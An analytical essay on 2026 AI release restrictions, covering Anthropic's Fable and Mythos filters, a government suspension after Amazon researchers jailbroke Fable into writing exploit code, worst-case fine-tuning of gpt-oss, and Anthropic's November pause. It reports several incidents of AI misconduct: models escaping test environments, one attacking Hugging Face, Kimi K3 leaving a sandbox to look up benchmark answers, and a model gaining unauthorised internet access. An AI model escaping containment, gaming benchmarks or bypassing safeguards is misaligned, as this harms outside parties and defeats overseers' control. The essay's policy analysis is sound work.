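The limits on distillation and AI development are the clearest case so far of a restriction that protects a company's product. Unlike a hacking filter, which stops people who might attack a hospital, these two filters stop people who might build a rival to Claude, something Anthropic's terms of service already forbade. Anthropic calls the original limit on development one of its "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the system card. In the launch announcement, it offered security and biology researchers a way to apply for exemptions, but offered none to AI developers.

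There is also a safety argument for both. Anthropic said distillation could give other models abilities close to those of its best models, and that their developers might release them without safeguards. This argument was strong for Mythos Preview, whose answers included working attacks. It is weaker for Fable, because anyone who asks it about hacking gets answers from Opus 4.8. A copied model could still learn Fable's general programming skill, which is also useful for hacking.

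Lambert also doubts Anthropic's account of how rivals copy its models, and he wants the company to publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge. He suspects that AI companies could do more to stop copying, but only by making their products less capable. If he is right, Anthropic accepts some copying to keep its products capable. That would suggest the company cares about the danger of copying, but not more than it cares about the quality of its products.

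Anthropic said it limited Fable's use for AI development because it worried that the model would speed up other developers, who might not have similar safeguards. The system card also gives a less obvious reason: if Claude had a hidden tendency to undermine its users' work, a rival that used it to build advanced AI could pass the problem on to its own models. Discouraging rivals from relying on Claude reduces that risk, which Anthropic already considered very low.

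But the filter didn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, and Anthropic exempted itself. According to Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model agree not to use it for advanced AI research, while everyone else could. He reasoned that the most advanced AI would then stop advancing. This would work only until somebody overtook the leader, and a leader who expected that would have little reason to agree. Still, the proposal shows a gap in Anthropic's argument, since it is odd to slow everyone except the company in front if the worry is the overall pace of AI development.

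Anthropic had partly answered this on 4 June, five days before the launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it published an essay saying the world should have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development. It also indicated it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. Limiting what rivals can do with Fable is equally consistent with that position and with wanting to stay ahead for commercial reasons. No user could tell from the filter's behaviour which motive was behind it.

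### The government's order and the suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

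The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is a major seller of its models, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including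 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

If those results are right, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back, but others can easily check the claim. The Center for AI Safety counters that Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people can easily get past them, the public version is dangerous too. It adds that governments intervene over comparable risks from other technologies.

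The disagreement turns on what the bypass reached. Anthropic says that it reached only the safety margin, where Fable refuses harmless work as a precaution. An official who had just learned of the report could not easily know that, and might reasonably have worried that a bigger breach would follow. Anthropic accepted part of this point. It wrote that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so governments had no standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score a jailbreak on four things:

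- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July after almost three weeks.

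By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raised more false alarms, so the settlement left customers with more interruptions to harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

### When a government imposes the restriction

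When the government orders a restriction, the company is no longer deciding about its own product, so the restriction isn't editorial control. Anthropic objected publicly to switching Fable off and lost sales by doing it, so nobody could plausibly accuse it of seeking publicity or creating scarcity. That left the government's motives in question. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military uses of Claude. The Stimson Center warns that officials could use export controls to discipline companies that defy them. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the order came so soon after the dispute, but Amazon's report shows that there was also a specific security concern.

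A government could in principle make a restriction more effective because it can bind every company at once, but this order bound only one. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and by Anthropic's account it could do everything in Amazon's report, so an attacker could immediately use it instead. The government then began to close that gap by asking OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI did so.

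The order's terms were also a poor match for the danger. An American criminal can exploit a jailbreak as well as a foreign one, and a foreign hospital may need help with its defences. Cutting off Mythos 5 made even less sense as a response to the bypass, because its users already had the model without the filters against hacking. The order is easier to understand if officials mainly wanted to keep the underlying ability out of foreign hands. Glasswing partners could still use Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, and the AI Security Institute had found it about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

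A company can end a restriction it imposed itself, but here Anthropic had to satisfy officials who had published no criteria for it to meet. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the government had required, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies the lack of a set process as the most important lesson of the episode. Anthropic wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That is reasonable, though Anthropic's own condition for ending the April restriction had been no clearer.

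Orders based on nationality have side effects. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by choosing Chinese AI, since Washington has shown that it can withdraw American models without notice. If those countries choose open-weight models, neither the American nor the Chinese government will be able to switch them off.

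### Does safety always suit Anthropic?

Stratechery's general explanation for these events is that safety and commercial interest favor the same decisions at Anthropic. It argues that companies spend billions on training, but competitors soon copy the results and the price of a model falls. To make lasting profits, a developer has to slow the copying, deal directly with users, and learn from how they work. Anthropic can give a safety reason for each of these. It blocks distillation to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to catch people who evade the filters.

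Stratechery argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough. It finds this more worrying than cynicism, because sincere people can justify almost anything to themselves. It reads the hidden limit on AI development as evidence that they believe nobody else should be building such models. The limit also gave some support to the Pentagon's complaint, because it showed that Anthropic could and would secretly weaken a customer's model.

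Anthropic's defenders think the company keeps harming itself. Its filters annoyed paying customers, and its warnings about Mythos's hacking skills drew the attention of officials. Those officials then shut down its best product over a bypass that revealed only capabilities that other models also had.

| Decision or event | How it helped Anthropic's business | How it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings about Mythos | Attention from customers and investors | Attention from the government |
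| Rerouting of hacking and biology | Made a public release possible | Frustrated programmers and scientists |
| Keeping data for 30 days | Could be valuable for training later | Put off customers who had been promised no storage |
| Limits on copying and AI development | Slowed competitors | Cost little revenue, but damaged trust |
| Suspension from 12 June to 1 July | None that is obvious | Lost sales just after a launch |

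Stratechery's reading fits the limits on copying and AI development very well, because those limits affected few customers and slowed the people most likely to compete with Anthropic. The reading fits the biology filter less well. Scientists are potential customers, and blocking nearly everything they ask neither makes a model harder to copy nor brings in useful data.

Rerouting was a financial sacrifice only if Anthropic would otherwise have sold the model without filters. The company had said in April that it would not do that, and it is doubtful that the government would have allowed it after the June order. Releasing the model with filters made money compared with keeping it off the market. The suspension doesn't show that Anthropic was willing to make a sacrifice either, because the company didn't choose it. At most, the suspension shows that warning people about its own model carried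 a risk, which Anthropic may not have foreseen.

How Anthropic handles the stored data may eventually provide a better test. It promised not to train new models on the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Stratechery predicts that, if customers don't leave over the policy, Anthropic will sooner or later start training on the data, perhaps giving safety as the reason. That would support the view that its safety measures tend to become business advantages. As long as Anthropic keeps deleting the data, though, it is giving up something its competitors would love to have.

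## Open-weight models: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

When the US government objected to Fable in June 2026, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer and brought it back with a new filter. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither, because it can't recall the copies, monitor how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards.

An open-weight developer therefore has to apply any restriction before release. It can delay the release, or it can change the training so that the model can do less even after a user removes its safeguards. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data in 2026.

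### OpenAI's delay and its worst-case tests

OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a product reason, writing on X that the research team had done something unexpected and needed more time. In July he announced a second delay for more safety tests and pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them on 5 August, about three weeks later than it had planned in July.

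A three-week delay makes almost no difference to criminals who will get the model in August anyway. The delay could reduce harm only if OpenAI was willing to change or withhold the model in response to bad test results.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That says little about what an attacker could do after retraining it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do to the larger of the two gpt-oss models:

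1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It stayed about as good at other work.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, to answer specialist questions, and to find errors that another OpenAI model had planted in laboratory instructions.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

The biology training worked fairly well, partly because the model no longer refused. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, on one of the company's own biology tests, and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

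The hacking training barely helped. The trained model scored below o3 on every test, usually because it used its time poorly or stopped too soon. Neither model could get through a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could tolerate that many failures when searching a private copy of the code, but probably not on a live system, where somebody might notice.

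A real attacker might do better than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used limited training data and simple tools, and did not put back the dangerous biology documents it had filtered out of the original training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation affects every release decision, but a company that hosts its model can correct a mistake later.

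### How marginal risk entered the decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests of whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, OpenAI uses "High" for a model that gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability.

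The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and found that, on most evaluations, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The retrained version scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. But OpenAI had not retrained its rivals' models in the same way, so the difference between the worst cases was probably smaller than that.

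Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were published. Another open-weight model was a sensible baseline, because a criminal can run it unsupervised as a substitute for gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 shows roughly how capable gpt-oss was, but it is less useful for showing what people already had, because the researchers used a version of o3 that complied with dangerous biology requests and was not available to the public.

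Marginal risk alone would be a poor rule, because small increases can add up to a large one, as with GPT-2's staged release. Wallace and colleagues warn about this, and it is why the first question matters. A fixed limit stops small increases from adding up beyond it, provided the company keeps to it when a model gets there.

The tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish, so the delay probably prevented no harm, although OpenAI could not have known that when it began testing. The episode is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, because gpt-oss was free to download and delaying it three weeks cost the company almost nothing. A better test of OpenAI's sincerity would be an open-weight model that reached "High" after the company had promised to release it.

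OpenAI had also tried to reduce gpt-oss's biology knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the amount of some other biology data. To measure the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect.

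### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had a harder problem, because its model was already very good at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the tasks on which it rewarded the model. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

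Moonshot then measured the difference on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of a running copy of the program with its usual defences on.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
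| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cut looks large or small depending on the comparison. The released model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% versus 9.5%), but it kept 48 of the 57 points that the unfiltered model had gained over Kimi K3.

Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All four scores would fit a test with only 21 tasks, of which the models solved 19, 18, 17 and 7. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks without the data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test with several hundred tasks would provide much firmer evidence.

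An attacker could also make up the difference by trying more often, since an extra attempt on a private copy of a program costs very little. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the released model would solve about 89% of the tasks in four attempts and 94% in five. These estimates are probably too high, because the model may be unable to solve some tasks however often it tries.

The cut was probably small because hacking uses many of the same skills as programming. A model that can understand a large program, run tools and keep working through failures has most of what it needs to write an attack, and Moonshot wanted to keep those abilities. The gpt-oss tests support this, since training on hacking exercises hardly helped a model that was generally weak at long tasks. Removing data might work better in biology, where more of the danger may come from specialised facts, but OpenAI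 only halved its data, which was too mild a change to test this.

### Is the cut a safety measure?

Anyone frustrated by the cut can use V4.1-Flash instead, which was slightly better at hacking than the released K3.1 Pro, according to Moonshot's own figures. Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have been the best open-weight hacking model on this test, but only by about five points.

Moonshot instead defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. It says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), and according to Maier, it claims that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But closed models have filters and companies watching their users, so they are not an adequate substitute for a model that a criminal can run in private. A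 developer could therefore follow Moonshot's rule exactly and still give criminals an ability that none of them had before.

Defenders had hardly any time to prepare before the weights were released. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Most organisations can't find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes in twelve days. Moonshot argues that open weights let more defenders inspect their own code, including old systems that nobody else checks. That is a reasonable argument for publishing, but removing hacking skill makes the model slightly worse for these defenders as well as for attackers.

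The measure fits the way the harm would occur because every copy of the model lacks the knowledge, whereas refusals stop being a barrier once one person posts a version without them. Someone could retrain K3.1 Pro on security material, much of which is public, but this takes skill and, for a model with nearly three trillion parameters, a great deal of computing power, so a petty criminal would have to wait for someone else to do it.

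Anyone with enough chips can test the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AISI did when it compared the model with Mythos 5. But only Moonshot has the version trained with the hacking material, so nobody else can measure how much removing that material reduced the model's hacking ability.

On balance, the cut is a real safety measure with a very small effect. Moonshot also gave up little that customers would pay for. It reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The company had other reasons to appear careful. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Constantin adds that Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers, and that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned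 Nvidia chips. None of this shows why Moonshot made the cut, but the cut would have been a sensible precaution even for a company that cared only about selling abroad.

Moonshot still published the score with and without the safeguard, which larger companies rarely do. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. If they gave it, outsiders could see which kinds of data are worth removing.

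### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability gap between open and closed models limits what a closed developer can achieve by restricting a release. Researchers usually measure this gap by taking a new open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that performed equally well, and counting the months between the two releases.

Zhang cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other groups' data to put the general gap at four to eight months, and says it has narrowed over two years. AISI ran its own hacking tests in July 2026, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The best open-weight model then available, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from four months earlier on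 the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Zhang | General ability | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI's trends report | General ability, from external data | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
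| AISI on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking, against Mythos 5 | About 5 months, from sale to published weights |

AISI concludes from the last comparison that the gap has stayed roughly the same. Its July figures may slightly overstate the gap, because its testers did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance. The figures for simulated networks also come from few tests, and a model can get stuck on one difficult step for reasons that have little to do with hacking.

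The American government's testing centre instead combines results from many benchmarks into one estimate of ability, using a statistical approach from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each task. Its estimate for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because NIST, the centre's parent agency, had results from only one benchmark with 41 tasks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Despite this gap, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only three months later, so a gap in scores is a poor guide to how long a restriction will last.

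Release dates can also understate how far an open-weight model lags when a company withholds its own model. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, but more than eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking. Defenders could have had those extra three months too if Anthropic had given them access immediately.

The gap between closed and open-weight models limits the total time that a closed developer's restrictions can work. If the gap is five months and a company gives defenders a model three months before everyone else, its public filters need to hold for only two more months, because after that an attacker can use open weights. Giving defenders a year of early access would not keep the capability from anyone who can run the open-weight model. The cost of running one may not stop many people, since a long attack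 on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

A gap of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. But as far as Anthropic knew, most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. A closed developer can do more to speed up patching than to extend the gap, because the gap ends when another company decides to publish. The first open-weight developer to reach a given ability makes that decision for everyone, so its restraint can matter more than another month of restraint by Anthropic or OpenAI.

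### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, American companies argued publicly about whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the government not to restrict them. More than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

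When critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, Amodei replied that the company had never called for one. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", and said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. But he wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on selling advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

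Almost everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. OpenAI and Google also depend mainly on closed models, and signing the letter did not oblige them to publish any weights. Not everyone at OpenAI was enthusiastic about open weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who feared that a world dominated by open weights would become "a dystopian hellscape".

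Dries Buytaert, who created the open-source publishing software Drupal, defended open weights in *Responsibility follows control*. He argues that a model causes harm only through a series of human decisions, and that each person should be responsible for the decisions they controlled. The developer is responsible for training, testing and the choice to publish, and the site that distributes the weights is responsible for showing where they came from. A company that builds the model into a product is responsible for what it lets the product do, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where the law sets separate duties for car makers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

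Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Without the second condition, a ban might only move the download to another country. He also worries that rules only the largest companies can meet would protect them from competition. In July he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

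His principle works well for companies that build products, because they can limit what a model may do and a court can find them. It works less well for a criminal who runs the weights in private, because that person controls everything and has no intention of being responsible, so assigning blame afterwards protects nobody. The principle also puts a heavier duty on the open-weight developer than its supporters tend to emphasise, because publishing the weights is the last decision the developer controls.

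The demand for clear evidence is the hardest part to defend, because a government can reverse a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release. Buytaert also counts only mass casualties or similarly systemic harm as catastrophic, so a model that helped criminals break into many small hospitals might never qualify. But a government that could block models on weak evidence could use that power against companies it disliked, as some people suspected after the order against Fable.

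Amodei and Buytaert disagree less than the argument over the letter suggests. Both accept that some future model may be too dangerous to publish, and both want developers to test before they release. They differ mainly on whether a developer should have to pass a test before release or a government should have to prove that a model is dangerous. AISI reported its results for K3.1 Pro only after the weights were public. A mandatory test would have produced such results while Moonshot could still act on them, but Moonshot is in Beijing, and neither Britain nor the United States could have made it wait.

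## Anthropic's pause of November 2026: release, training and internal use

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive went beyond asking for mandatory tests and proposed laws to slow the development of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also described steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. There were at least four, and only one restricted a release, though several news reports described them as a single pause.

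### What Anthropic held back

Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks. But the six weeks applied to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that did not exist yet. The pause in general release had no end date and began before the essay appeared. Rojas (2026) distinguished the two measures in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

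| What Anthropic did | Harm this could reduce | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Paused the general release of new frontier models | Misuse by the public | When misuse classifiers are good enough for more capable models |
| Limited its staff's use of one frontier model | Damage the model does while running inside Anthropic | After more testing, with better monitoring and controls |
| Delayed pretraining of the next model from November to January | Theft of a more powerful model, and faults in how it behaves | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
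| Will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | AI speeding up its own development faster than people can check it | After 14 days for each model, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

The pause in general release is the measure most like the earlier restrictions on GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. Its existing models stayed on sale, including Fable 5.2, which had come out on 9 November. The pause could therefore prevent only the misuse that a newer model would have added to what was already possible with Fable 5.2 or a competitor's model. Amodei did not name the delayed models or describe their capabilities, so outsiders can't estimate how much misuse that is. He also did not publish the standard the classifiers have to meet.

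In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair software before the public got the model. The November pause mainly gives Anthropic's engineers time to improve its filters. That helps if the better filters are ready before someone else releases a model with the same capabilities and weaker protection. Anthropic paused only general release, so it could still give a new model to vetted security teams, which would give them a head start too.

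The training delay addresses theft and alignment. Anthropic wanted better security around its weights before it had a more valuable set to protect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues a thief could have used. If some were serious, the repairs also protect the weights of Mythos 5.2, which thieves could have taken whether or not Anthropic trained a successor.

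Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. These transfers may matter more than the six-week pause, since the earlier ones have no end date.

Under the new rule, a model that advances the frontier can't contribute for its first 14 days to research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Amodei called the rule an experiment.

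### Harm from models inside the company

A release restriction determines which outsiders can use a model, but it has no effect on what the model does on the developer's own computers. Staff use a new model before anyone else, and they sometimes switch off its safeguards to measure its full ability. If the model then attacks another company, the release restriction does not protect that company.

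Several models escaped internal tests in 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by an autonomous AI system, and a few days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's models had also reached outside companies during internal testing. Johnson writes that Google's and Meta's models had also escaped their test environments.

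OpenAI was testing two models when the attack took place, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a successor that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had already begun to release GPT-5.6, but the test had removed both models' guardrails, so GPT-5.6 Sol was running in a form that ordinary customers could not get. Keeping both models off the market would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing.

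A milder incident involved Mythos in early April, around the time Anthropic announced that it would withhold the model from the public. A version under test emailed Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, to tell him it was on the internet. Restricting Mythos to about 50 organisations may have been a good defence against criminals, but it was irrelevant to this problem.

The 14-day wait would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in a test and a company can still test a new model during those two weeks. Limiting how many employees use a model would not necessarily have helped either, but better monitoring might have. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its models were doing, the earliest in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging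 Face's announcement. The monitoring and controls that Anthropic strengthened while limiting internal use come closest, of everything it announced, to addressing that failure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He worried that the next such incident would involve a more capable model, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This forecast is contestable, but if it is even roughly right, restrictions on sales address a shrinking share of the danger.

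### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI could accelerate AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses it to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would delay certain milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest version of the model to estimate how long the measures would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

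| Measure | Main assumption | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | The wait applies throughout the acceleration | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | The same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
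| 60- to 90-day wait | The same | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Research continues with the previous model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | The same | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. The two sets of results also come from versions of the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

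The six-week delay achieves so little in this forecast because it happens once and most research continues in the meantime. Lifland's estimate implies that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he suspects that the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei is more optimistic about the delay's effect. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, he wrote that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The two may be estimating different delays, since Anthropic's next model could be several weeks late while the world's first dangerous model arrives almost on schedule, perhaps from another company.

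A waiting period does more because it applies again with every new model. But it doesn't stop research, since staff carry on with the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 25% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. These small losses add up over many models. A long wait also causes less delay per day of waiting than a short one. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days if the wait is 14 days, and by 2.1 days if it is 60.

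All of this depends on the wait covering every improvement, but Anthropic has promised to wait only for models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. A company could release a long series of slightly better versions internally and argue that none of them advanced the frontier. If competitors do not wait, they may also reach the milestones first.

These figures estimate when a capability will first exist in a laboratory, not when it will be misused. A criminal without inside access has to wait until someone sells it, publishes it or lets it leak. Pausing general release could therefore keep a dangerous skill from petty criminals for months without delaying any of the milestones in the table, so the "2 to 3 days" figure is not evidence that the release pause is worthless. Nobody has published an estimate of that pause's effect on misuse, which would require knowing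 what the delayed models can do and how soon attackers could find a substitute.

The value of a few weeks' delay depends on how people use the time. Amodei argued in September that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not add that much time. Even their 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about a third of a year.

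### Will competitors follow?

Amodei's case for acting alone is again the "race to the top". His clearest example in the November essay is that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

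The theory is probably partly true, since AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But the recruitment story comes from Anthropic and makes it look good. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may give the reasons they think it wants to hear, and then mislead its competitors about what matters to recruits.

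His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its example encourages other companies to do the same. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, but argues that it can also do more to raise other companies' standards. He also concedes that a company that is behind can raise them to some extent. That weakens the argument for staying in front, because a company in second place could set many of the same examples while putting less pressure on others to hurry.

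Events so far don't show whether the November measures will spread. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay later the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. But OpenAI had already slowed down because of an accident of its own. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It would be much better evidence for Amodei's theory if OpenAI or Google adopted a waiting period without being prompted by a law or an accident.

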